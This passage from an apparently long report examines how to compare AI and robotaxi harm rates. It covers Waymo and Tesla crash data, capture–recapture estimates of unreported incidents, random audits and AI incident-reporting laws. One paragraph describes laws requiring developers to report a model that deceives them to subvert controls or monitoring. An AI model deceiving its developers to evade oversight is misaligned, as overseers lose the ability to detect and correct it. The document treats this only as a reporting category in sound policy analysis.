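| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The correction for unreported injury crashes explains little of the first result. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. If human crashes are missing from the other two rows, Waymo's advantage is larger than those rows show.

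Waymo probably detects and reports nearly all crashes with these outcomes, because it operates a fleet with good telemetry and is required to report them. It also has no attribution problem, because when a car has no human driver, the automated system must have been driving.

### Independent checks on Waymo

The main outside check is the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It reviewed accounts of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. An airbag deployment counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Of the 736 relevant crashes, only 22% met this standard, including 64 in which a Waymo was driving itself.

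Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for injury crashes. The injury result is very close to Waymo's own finding, which is reassuring, although both studies rely on the reports Waymo sent to NHTSA.

IIHS and Waymo disagree more about San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the IIHS result might be weak because of inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. If people in San Francisco report few minor crashes, IIHS will underestimate the human crash rate and therefore Waymo's advantage. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where it drives most, which would raise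 the human benchmark if those streets are more dangerous. Such differences in method can change a city's result by more than most competing companies are likely to differ.

Judging severity from a company's own written accounts could also make a company that writes brief ones seem to have fewer serious crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar standard to the written accounts and checked its answers against the other fields in each report. Among crashes where the report named a police agency, the model classified 46% as not reportable because the account never mentioned the police.

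Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because a driverless taxi on its way to a customer has no occupants who could be injured. In Jang's comparison, someone was injured in 14% of driverless crashes with an empty car, 44% of those with a passenger, and 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven vehicles. Jang calculated that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

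Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, and that airbags fire whether or not the car is occupied. Since its airbag rate is also 82% lower, empty cars cannot be the main explanation. By a rough calculation, if all its driverless crashes had led to injury as often as those with a passenger, Waymo's injury rate would rise by about 56%, to just over 1 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate. This assumes that trips with passengers are otherwise similar to those without, which Jang doubts.

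Insurance claims depend less on Waymo's own reporting, because the injured person or the owner of the damaged car files them. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, part of its work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving the newest cars, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones.

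These results apply to the places and conditions where Waymo drives. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways and cannot adjust for the time of day, and the cities it covers get little snow. Quartz (2026) notes analysts' concern that the cars use only roads that Waymo has already mapped. Strong evidence shows that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on those roads, but it does not show how Waymo compares with a robotaxi company that does not publish its miles.

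Some severity thresholds work badly even when applied to both sides of a comparison. Jang found 791 reported crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. The automated car was usually standing still, so damage alone should have produced the opposite pattern. Operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, perhaps because of a broken sensor. When Jang counted every towed crash as severe, the share of crashes that involved reversing was ten times as high for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained. A good threshold depends on something the company does not decide, such as whether a person went to hospital.

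### Tesla's mismatched comparison

Tesla publishes how many miles its customers drive between "major collisions" while using Full Self-Driving. These are mainly crashes in which an airbag or a similar device deploys. Tesla's comparison figure for the average American driver comes from a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Cars often need towing after crashes too mild to set off an airbag, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The figure for average drivers therefore covers a much broader class of crashes.

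Tesla executives had said that the company's driver-assistance systems were ten times as safe as the average driver. For a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, counted airbag crashes for both and got a figure of about three times. The mismatch in severity thresholds had therefore more than tripled the apparent advantage.

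Tesla defends the tow-away sample as the closest match to its own threshold. It notes that about 72% of the crashes in a broader federal database caused only property damage. That is a good reason to reject the broader database, but the tow-away sample also records airbag deployments, so Tesla could have selected only the crashes that met its own threshold.

Benedetti did not conclude that Teslas using the system are three times as safe. The average Tesla is about 4 years old and the average American car almost 13, and newer cars of most makes have better safety equipment. The tenfold claim also included Autopilot, which drivers use mainly on highways. In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation and began claiming a sevenfold advantage, but it kept the mismatch between the airbag and tow-truck thresholds.

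Tesla considers a different comparison the most valid, between its cars with Full Self-Driving on and its cars driven manually. Its advantage is that both groups use the same telemetry, so if the telemetry captures the same share of collisions in each group, that share cancels out. The comparison also shows a smaller benefit. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, used Tesla's figures of 8.9 million miles per major collision with the system on and 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, a ratio of 1.8. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting requests for regulatory exemptions, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than in those manually driven cars, depending on the type of road.

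Drivers choose when to use Full Self-Driving, however, and Koopman argues that they probably use it on easier roads and in better conditions. Tesla also attributes a crash to the system only if it was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, Tesla presumably counts the crash as manual driving, which makes Full Self-Driving look safer and manual driving look more dangerous.

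Differences in severity thresholds can also make Tesla look worse. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's estimate that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. But NHTSA's rules can require a robotaxi company to report a scraped bollard, which Tesla's definition of a minor collision may not cover. Tesla also calculated the human figure indirectly, by multiplying its estimate of major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars.

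Even fatal crashes can be left out of crash records for Level 2 driving systems, as Ford's two BlueCruise crashes nearly were. Deaths involving chatbots can also be missed, because a coroner may record a suicide without seeing the conversations that preceded it. Incident data may therefore capture far less than 100% of AI-related deaths.

### Fewer events, wider margins

Severe harms are rare, so counting only those makes the results less precise. Statisticians usually model such counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes how much the number of independent events varies by chance when their average rate is constant. The table shows the range of averages consistent with each count at the 95% confidence level.

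| Events observed | 95% interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | Waymo's serious-injury crashes in Atlanta |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | Waymo's serious-injury crashes in all cities |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | – |
| 14 | 7.7 to 23.5 | Tesla's robotaxi crashes in Austin |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | – |
| 183 | 157 to 212 | Waymo's injury crashes in all cities |

The top of the interval is more than nine times the bottom when there are 4 events, and one and a half times the bottom when there are 100.

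Waymo's overall result for serious injuries passes this test. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, and even 8.8 would be 85% fewer. For Atlanta, Waymo's page shows 100% fewer serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two in the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there, and a count of zero is compatible with an average of two. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), published when the company had far fewer miles, says such counts "only provide performance bounds". Waymo still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough.

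Comparing two companies is harder than comparing Waymo with human drivers, because both companies have few crashes and the true difference between them is probably smaller. Suppose two robotaxi companies drive the same distance, and one has 4 serious crashes and the other 8. Even if their true rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. Chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as 100 and 200. An analyst may therefore have to choose between common harms, which companies capture unevenly, and severe harms, which are too rare to show a difference between the companies.

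Severe harms may also have different causes from common ones. Even among crashes, Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type. It had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Chatbots are likely to vary more across types of harm. A company could train its model to respond very well to suicidal users but do nothing about emotional dependency or bad tax advice, and ranking vendors by deaths would miss those failures.

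### Following one company over time

Another approach is to compare a company with its own past. If the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for two years, then

**recorded rate₂ ÷ recorded rate₁ = (harm rate₂ ÷ harm rate₁) × (capture rate₂ ÷ capture rate₁)**

The last term is 1 if the capture rate stays constant. If the harm rate halves but better monitoring doubles the capture rate, the recorded rate stays the same.

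Tesla's older Autopilot figures show how hard it is to rule out other causes when a crash rate changes. According to InsideEVs, Tesla reported one crash every 3.35 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2018 and one every 7.44 million in the first quarter of 2025. The reported crash rate therefore fell by 55%, while the rate for Teslas without Autopilot rose by 27%. Drivers may have started using Autopilot more on easy roads and driving the difficult ones themselves, which would lower the first rate and raise the second. Tesla's past problem with data collection may also have affected the figures.

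Mengesha and colleagues developed the most systematic version of this approach for AI. An analyst first writes a precise question specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using direct measurements if they exist and indirect data or expert judgment if they don't. If the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. Finally, the analyst uses the trends in harm and exposure to place the problem in one of four categories.

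| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

A simulation tests how easily errors in the estimates could change the category, and leaves the question unclassified when either trend is too close to flat.

For chatbots and self-harm in the United States, the researchers used web-traffic shares to extend ChatGPT's user numbers to other chatbots, which gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and the researchers applied that figure to every month and every vendor. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the chatbot responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

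On these estimates, harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.67 while relevant conversations tripled, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level (1.67 ÷ 3). This puts the problem in the "mitigating" category, even though more people were harmed in total.

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives the average share of bad responses. That share fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models.

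OpenAI had published the 0.15% share only once, in October 2025, and nobody knows whether it was the same in early 2024. An error in the share would greatly change the estimated growth in total harm but would not affect the harm rate. If the share was 0.10% throughout 2024 and 0.15% in 2025, for example, relevant conversations would have risen 4.5-fold and harmful ones 2.5-fold, but harm per relevant conversation would still have fallen to 0.56 of its earlier level.

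The assumption about bad responses matters much more. OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the share of bad responses in ordinary use is probably lower. If it was a tenth as high in both years, the trend would be unchanged, but the number of harmful conversations in 2025 would be 400,000 instead of 4 million. If OpenAI's changes helped more in its tests than in real conversations, 0.56 would overstate the improvement. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good response, and a change in that definition would affect the trend just as a change in detection would.

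Other vendors may not have improved as ChatGPT did. OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so other vendors' performance increasingly matters. Suppose that every chatbot responded badly 60% of the time in 2024, that the others stayed at 60% in 2025, and that ChatGPT had 65% of that year's conversations. The overall share of bad responses would then be about 43%, and harm per conversation would have fallen to 0.71 of its 2024 level. The finding that harm per conversation fell is therefore fairly robust, but the size of the fall depends on how other vendors performed.

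The method applies OpenAI's figures to every vendor, so it cannot show whether Gemini is safer than ChatGPT. Separate data from each vendor would show which one improved faster, but still not which was safer. If one company's recorded harm per conversation halves and another's stays flat, the first may still do more harm, because each company's unknown capture rate cancels out of its own trend but not out of a comparison of their levels.

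## How can the incidents nobody reported be estimated?

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases two incomplete lists have both missed. Researchers could also use it to estimate an AI vendor's capture rate, as long as someone outside the company has collected incidents independently.

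### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose a vendor publishes 120 incidents for one year. A consumer group collects 50 incidents involving the same product from its members, and 30 of them are also on the vendor's list. The vendor therefore published 30 of the group's 50 incidents, or 60%. If the group's incidents are typical, the vendor's capture rate is 60% and the true total is 120 ÷ 0.6, or 200. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the number of incidents on both:

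**estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

The two lists contain 140 different incidents (120 + 50 − 30), so about 60 are on neither. If the vendor supplied its internal log instead of its published list, the same calculation would give its detection rate.

Chance has a large effect on the estimate when the overlap is small. Many studies use the Chapman estimator, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 198, with a 95% interval from about 161 to 235, so the vendor's capture rate could be between 51% and 75%.

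Road-safety researchers often compare police records with hospital records. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* (Sango, Testa and colleagues, 2016) does so for four months in Bamako, Mali. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* (Samuel, Sankhulani and colleagues, 2012) studies a year of road deaths in the Lilongwe district of Malawi. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Rolland, Garnier and colleagues, 2021) compares side-effect reports made to the French drug-safety system with patient records at a hospital in Angers.

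| Cases | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total | Share on first list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road victims, Bamako | 1,432 (police) | 3,587 (health facilities) | 603 | 8,512 | 17% |
| Road deaths, Bamako | 57 (police) | 54 (health facilities) | 31 | 99 | 58% |
| Road deaths, Lilongwe | 143 (police) | 97 (hospital) | 36 | 380 | 38% |
| Kidney injuries from drugs, Angers | 67 (side-effect reports) | 460 (hospital records) | 59 | 521 | 13% |

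The French study also shows how much reporting rates can differ between products. Doctors had reported 29.8% of the kidney injuries linked to antibiotics, but only 10.3% of those linked to a common group of blood-pressure drugs. Both rates are for the same injury in the same hospital, under a law that requires doctors to report serious side effects. If both groups of drugs had injured equal numbers of patients, doctors would have filed almost three times as many reports about the antibiotics.

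### When both lists catch the same cases

The formula works only if incidents on one list are no more likely than the rest to appear on the second. Severe incidents usually violate this assumption, because a death attracts attention from both the vendor and the press. The next table divides the same 120, 50 and 30 incidents by severity.

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 40 | 560 | 600 |
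| On the vendor's list | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| On the outside list | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| On both | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Estimate from the formula | 40 | 560 | 200 |

The formula gives the right total for each kind of incident, but only a third of the true total when the analyst combines them. The vendor captures 20% of incidents but appears to capture 60%, because the outside list consists mostly of severe incidents, which the vendor rarely misses.

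An analyst who knows how severe each incident was can estimate the total for each severity group separately and add the results. But the estimate for mild incidents then depends on three matches, and a fourth would lower it from 560 to 420.

In Bamako, police recorded a far larger share of deaths than of all victims, but estimating the total separately by severity raised it only from 8,512 to 8,523 because there were so few deaths. Estimating it separately by where victims were treated raised it to 10,322. Sango and colleagues concluded that the dependence between their lists had caused only limited bias. But separate estimates can correct only for characteristics that someone has recorded.

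The lists can also depend on each other because information passes between them. Ford learned of its San Antonio crash from a driver's post on a public forum, so the crash's appearance both online and in Ford's records doesn't show how well Ford's own monitoring works. Suppose the vendor in the first example learned of 10 of the 30 shared incidents from the consumer group. The vendor then found 110 incidents itself, 20 of which the group also found. The estimated total rises to 275, and the vendor's own detection rate is 40%.

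Secrecy has the opposite effect. If a vendor pays people to keep quiet about incidents it knows of, fewer of those incidents reach the outside list, so the overlap shrinks and the estimated total becomes too high.

An analyst can calculate how much dependence between the two lists would change the estimate. The vendor alone found 90 incidents, the group alone found 20, and both found 30. If being on one list multiplies the odds of being on the other by *k*, the number of incidents on neither list is *k* × (90 × 20) ÷ 30, or 60*k*. The estimated total is 200 if *k* is 1, 260 if it is 2, and 440 if it is 5.

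Analysts cannot determine *k* from the data, because they would need to know how many incidents are on neither list. A third list helps them model the dependence between the other two, as *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists* did with several databases in New Zealand. But *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) shows that even with many lists, estimating the total requires an assumption about how the lists depend on each other. The paper recommends giving a range for the total, based on limits to that dependence.

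### Can the AI trackers serve as the two lists?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor are a poor pair for this purpose because both rely heavily on the news and so tend to include and miss the same incidents. An estimate based on their overlap would therefore overstate the share of incidents that the press finds. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC, the third large tracker, records different fields from AIID, which makes it harder to match incidents between the two.

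Company filings are a more independent source, but Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to filings by type of risk. A match means that the company disclosed that type of risk, but the filing may not describe the same event, so the number of matches cannot serve as *m*.

Autonomous vehicles allow a better comparison. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised the correlation to no more than 0.199.

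This is good evidence that AIID's monthly counts do not track collisions. Some of the disagreement may come from scope, since AIID also included vehicle incidents outside California and incidents involving human-supervised Teslas. Abraham and colleagues compared only monthly totals, so their results do not give a capture rate. Matching individual crashes would give one for each company.

### Matching records of the same event

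A missed match makes the estimated total too high, and a false match makes it too low. In Bamako, a computer program found 400 matches, and people reading the records found another 203, mainly by comparing names. With only the program's matches, the estimate would have been about 12,800 victims instead of 8,512.

Samuel and colleagues had a harder task, because 46 of their 97 hospital records gave no age. Many victims had arrived dead and unidentified. The researchers accepted a match if one detail was missing and the rest agreed. Requiring ages to match more than doubled the estimated death rate. This changed the estimate far more than dividing the victims by sex or type of road user did.

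Some health systems avoid most of these problems. In *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women*, Taiwan's disease-control agency matched reports of miscarriage to medical records using each resident's unique number. It also compared the dates of vaccination and diagnosis, allowing a difference of up to seven days.

Chatbot records rarely have such a key. A news story may give a person's name and the month of a death, while the vendor's log contains an account number and an invented username. The person may have used several chatbots, and the vendor may have deleted the conversations. Emotional dependency develops over months, so there may be no date to compare. The two sources may also divide the harm into incidents differently, a problem that Paeth and colleagues describe for AI incidents in general. For example, a newspaper could treat a teenager's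 conversations as one incident while the vendor's log contains forty flags.

If poor records hid half of the 30 matches in the first example, the estimated total would double to 400 and the vendor's apparent capture rate would fall to 30%. A company that keeps little personal data could therefore look worse than one that identifies every user. Matching also requires the vendor's cooperation, since outsiders cannot search its log.

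### Electrek's search for Tesla's fatal crashes

Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its federal crash reports, according to Electrek, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. In 2026 Electrek began matching Tesla's redacted reports of fatal crashes to local news stories. The reports still show the city, month, time, vehicle, type of road and speed before the crash. Electrek converts the time to the local time zone and compares it with the time the police gave. It then checks that the place, vehicle and death also match, and that no other crash that month fits.

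By 15 October 2026 it had confirmed nine crashes. None of the original news coverage had mentioned driver assistance. In Moraine, Ohio, news outlets described the vehicle that killed a motorcyclist only as a sedan, but Tesla's report identified it as a Model X with driver assistance engaged.

The project reveals a good deal about crashes that Tesla reported, but it cannot by itself show how many Tesla failed to report. Electrek starts with the federal list, so every crash it matches is on that list. In the formula, n₂ and m are both 9, so the estimated total equals the number of crashes already on the federal list, whether Tesla reported every fatal crash or one in ten.

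To find crashes missing from the federal data, a researcher has to start with news reports or police records and check whether each crash appears there. In at least one case, Electrek noticed from news coverage that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from the federal data, and the crash appeared in the next release. That suggests a delay rather than a permanent gap, and one case is not enough to estimate a capture rate.

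A search in this direction is also limited because police crash records do not show whether an automated system was on, as *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out. Suppose a researcher collects 100 fatal Tesla crashes from local news and finds 30 in the federal data. Driver assistance may have been off in all of the other 70. The researcher would need data from those 70 cars to calculate what share of the relevant crashes Tesla reported. If the data showed that driver assistance was on in ten of them, Tesla would have reported 30 of 40, or 75%.

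### Auditing a random sample

A random sample avoids the problem of dependence because severe or famous cases are no more likely to be selected than others. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, demonstrated this with 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 patients whose cancer had returned. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 whose cancer had returned, only 12 of whom were among the 64.

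The 19 new cases represented about 98 unreported recurrences in the whole group, for an estimated total of 162 (95% interval 130 to 204). The hospitals had therefore reported about 40% of recurrences. This method requires no assumption about how the hospitals chose what to report.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out conditions for such a sample. Researchers should notify the people they select only after ordinary testing has closed, so that selection does not affect who comes forward. They must also be able to link the results to existing records, almost everyone selected must take part, and the test must be accurate. For a chatbot, auditors could draw random conversations after the vendor's software had processed them and judge each one without knowing whether the software had flagged it.

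Serious harms are so rare that a simple sample would have to be very large. Vendor A, the more careful of the two invented vendors, has 200 true incidents in 10 million sessions. Auditors would need to read about 1.5 million sessions to find 30 incidents.

Auditors could concentrate on suspicious sessions. Suppose a very sensitive filter picks out 100,000 sessions, and auditors read 5,000 of them and find 9 incidents. That implies about 180 incidents in the suspicious group. They also read 20,000 of the other 9.9 million sessions and find none. Finding none in a sample that size is compatible with an average of up to 3.7, so the unsuspicious group could contain up to about 1,800 incidents, and the audit would give a useful minimum but no firm total.

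To estimate missed incidents, auditors must also check conversations that the software did not flag. When Amazon's staff checked the company's reports of child abuse images, they learned how many were false alarms, but not how many images the software had missed.

Two detectors can provide a rough check on how many cases were missed. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) searched a sample of 2,000 prediction markets for one type of market, using one program that looked for keywords and another that compared meanings. The first found 49, the second found 56, and 30 were on both lists. Together they found 75, and capture–recapture gave an estimated total of 91. The paper treats this estimate as a diagnostic because it will be too low if both programs miss the same difficult cases. A vendor that ran two classifiers on its chat logs would have the same problem.

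Even a perfect audit of chat logs would measure harmful responses, not injuries.

### Test cases and surveys

A vendor can also test its monitoring with conversations it has already classified correctly. If auditors insert 200 harmful test conversations and the system flags 150, it detects about 75% of that kind of conversation, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. That rate applies only to the traffic the system monitors. Auditors should also check what happens to the flags, because the company does not learn about an incident from a flag that no one reads.

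The result depends on how closely the test cases resemble real ones. A monitor would look better when tested on obvious requests for a lethal dose than on a long role play in which the danger emerges slowly. A vendor that knows the test cases in advance could also tune its software to catch them. Transluce used simulated users to test how chatbots respond to people in crisis, and similar conversations could test whether a vendor's monitoring detects a bad response.

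Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find relevant entries in AIID, and compared its choices with those of a panel of people on two questions. The model differed from the panel members no more than they differed from each other. The researchers described this as a sanity check because it had too few data points to be statistically meaningful. It also tested only how well the model classified incidents already in the database.

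Surveys can reach people who were harmed but never appeared in any company's log. They work best for common problems. A survey of 5,000 users would find about 100 cases of a problem that affects 2% of them, but would probably miss a problem that affects 20 in a million. If only 5 of the 100 affected people had complained to the vendor, its complaints channel could have revealed at most 5% of the cases.

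An independent survey can also ask every vendor's users the same questions, so differences in the companies' monitoring do not affect the answers. It will still miss people who died, and people who depend heavily on a chatbot may not consider that a problem. Existing surveys mostly measure use. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from October 2025 in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. That helps estimate exposure, but not the number of people harmed.

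### When there is nothing to measure with

If none of these methods can be used, an analyst can still work out which conclusions hold for every plausible capture rate. The invented Vendors A and B had 144 and 40 recorded incidents from equal exposure. The table shows the possible true totals if their capture rates lie between 10% and 80%.

| Capture rate | Vendor A's true total | Vendor B's true total |
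|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,440 | 400 |
| 20% | 720 | 200 |
| 40% | 360 | 100 |
| 80% | 180 | 50 |

This range is wide but realistic, because studies of severe drug reactions have found reporting rates from 4% to about 72%. Vendor A could have had between 180 and 1,440 incidents, and Vendor B between 50 and 400. These ranges overlap, so the records do not show which company had more.

Vendor A has 3.6 times as many records as Vendor B (144 ÷ 40), so B actually had more incidents if A's capture rate is more than 3.6 times B's. For example, if 80% of A's incidents and 10% of B's were recorded, A had 180 incidents and B had 400. If the companies had different exposure, the analyst would use the ratio of their recorded incident rates instead of the ratio of their counts.

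Many corrections assume a single capture rate for all vendors. If an analyst assumes 40% for both vendors, the totals become 360 and 100, and A still has 3.6 times as many. A shared rate can make the overall total more accurate, but it cannot change the vendors' ranking. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, so their estimates have the same limit. Disproportionality analysis lets capture rates differ between vendors, but assumes that the gap is the same for every kind of harm.

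Assigning probabilities to the capture rates can also mislead if it ignores any evidence that A monitors its product much more closely than B, which is the reason to doubt the ranking. An analyst who ignores such evidence and treats every rate from 10% to 80% as equally likely for each vendor, independently of the other, would find only about a 5% chance that the ranking reverses.

A rough measurement of either vendor's capture rate may be enough to show which had more incidents. If an audit showed that Vendor B captured at least 23% of its incidents, B could have had no more than 174, while Vendor A would have had at least 180 even if it captured 80%. A would therefore have had more, though perhaps only slightly more. Evidence that A captured less than 36% would also show that A had more, because its total would exceed 400, the most B could have had.

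## Which reporting rules would reduce the bias?

The main AI incident laws require companies to report the incidents they know about, but none requires a company to measure its capture rate. Like NHTSA's crash order, under which the duty to report begins when a company has notice of a crash, these laws can raise the reporting rate but do much less to raise the detection rate.

### When the clock starts

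| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems and, in some cases, deployers | The company becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | "Without undue delay", which the Code of Practice turns into 2 to 15 days | In force since August 2025 |
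| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The company discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same kind of developer | The company determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The EU postponed its high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers the most advanced models and includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

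Under any of the four rules in the table, a company can comply in full whether it learns of an incident the same day or a year later. New York's wording, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is the hardest to evade because a company cannot delay its deadline by putting off a conclusion. But even NHTSA's broader definition of notice leaves out harms the company never learned of.

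The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York law cover very few harms. They define a critical safety incident in the same way. A death or injury counts if it results from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), from a loss of control over the model, or from a catastrophic risk that materialises. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A case in which a chatbot encouraged one teenager to harm himself would normally fall outside the definition.

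One kind of critical safety incident requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer will rarely discover such deception without good monitoring, so if two developers have equally deceptive models, the one that monitors less closely will probably have less to report.

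Outsiders will not be able to use these reports to compare companies. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine the two sets or share them with the public.

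The laws partly require developers to look for harm. Article 72 of the EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but this duty has been postponed. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and under Measure 3.5 signatories commit to similar monitoring. California and New York require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents. New York can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. A developer can limit the risk of a fine by promising very little, and the published frameworks differ widely in how much monitoring they describe.

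### Making companies look

After investigating Ford's two fatal crashes, the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require every new passenger car capable of Level 2 driving to have telematics that notify the manufacturer of crashes meeting the Standing General Order's criteria (H-26-2). A companion recommendation, H-26-3, would require these cars to record whether the driver-assistance system was available and engaged and what alerts it gave.

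There is good evidence that such a rule would raise detection, because automatic detection seems to have a large effect on what a company knows. Tesla learns of most of its reported crashes through telematics, while none of Ford's 35 reports clearly came from a signal sent by a customer's car. When EU rules stopped platforms from scanning for child abuse material, reports fell by more than half.

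H-26-2 would still leave gaps. A car can sense that an airbag has deployed, but not that a passenger went to hospital the next morning. The rule would also apply only to new cars, and the average American car is almost 13 years old. For years, a carmaker with many recent models on the road would detect a larger share of its crashes than one with an older fleet. A manufacturer could also comply with the rule but detect fewer crashes by setting the signal threshold as high as allowed, or by making the data connection easy for drivers to switch off.

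Consumer Reports proposed a different trigger during NHTSA's 2026 consultation. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that a manufacturer technically able to receive data from its vehicles or monitor their performance should have to identify and report incidents. This rule would have covered the Philadelphia crash, where Ford's own programmes had recorded both the airbag deployment and the use of BlueCruise. A company that collects data to improve its product could no longer say it had not noticed the crashes in that data.

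Under this proposal, a carmaker could escape the duty by building less capability. H-26-2 would avoid this problem by making the equipment compulsory. The two proposals would work best together, since H-26-2 would ensure that there are data for someone to read under this proposal. NHTSA adopted neither when it announced in May 2026 that it would keep the order in its current form.

If companies had to look for harm wherever they were technically able to, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers would have to check every conversation. A company that releases its model for people to download would have no duty, because it cannot check any. The rule would raise detection where it is already highest and could give companies a reason to prefer releases that nobody can monitor.

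Requiring vendors to give users an easy way to complain would be cheaper and less intrusive. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products. Of these, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, the app's maker will receive most of the complaints, and the developer of the underlying model will receive few unless the app's maker has to pass them on. China already requires AI services to provide a channel for users' reports. A vendor could hide the form behind several menus, so a regulator would need to check how many people use it.

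### What industry objects to, and what looking costs

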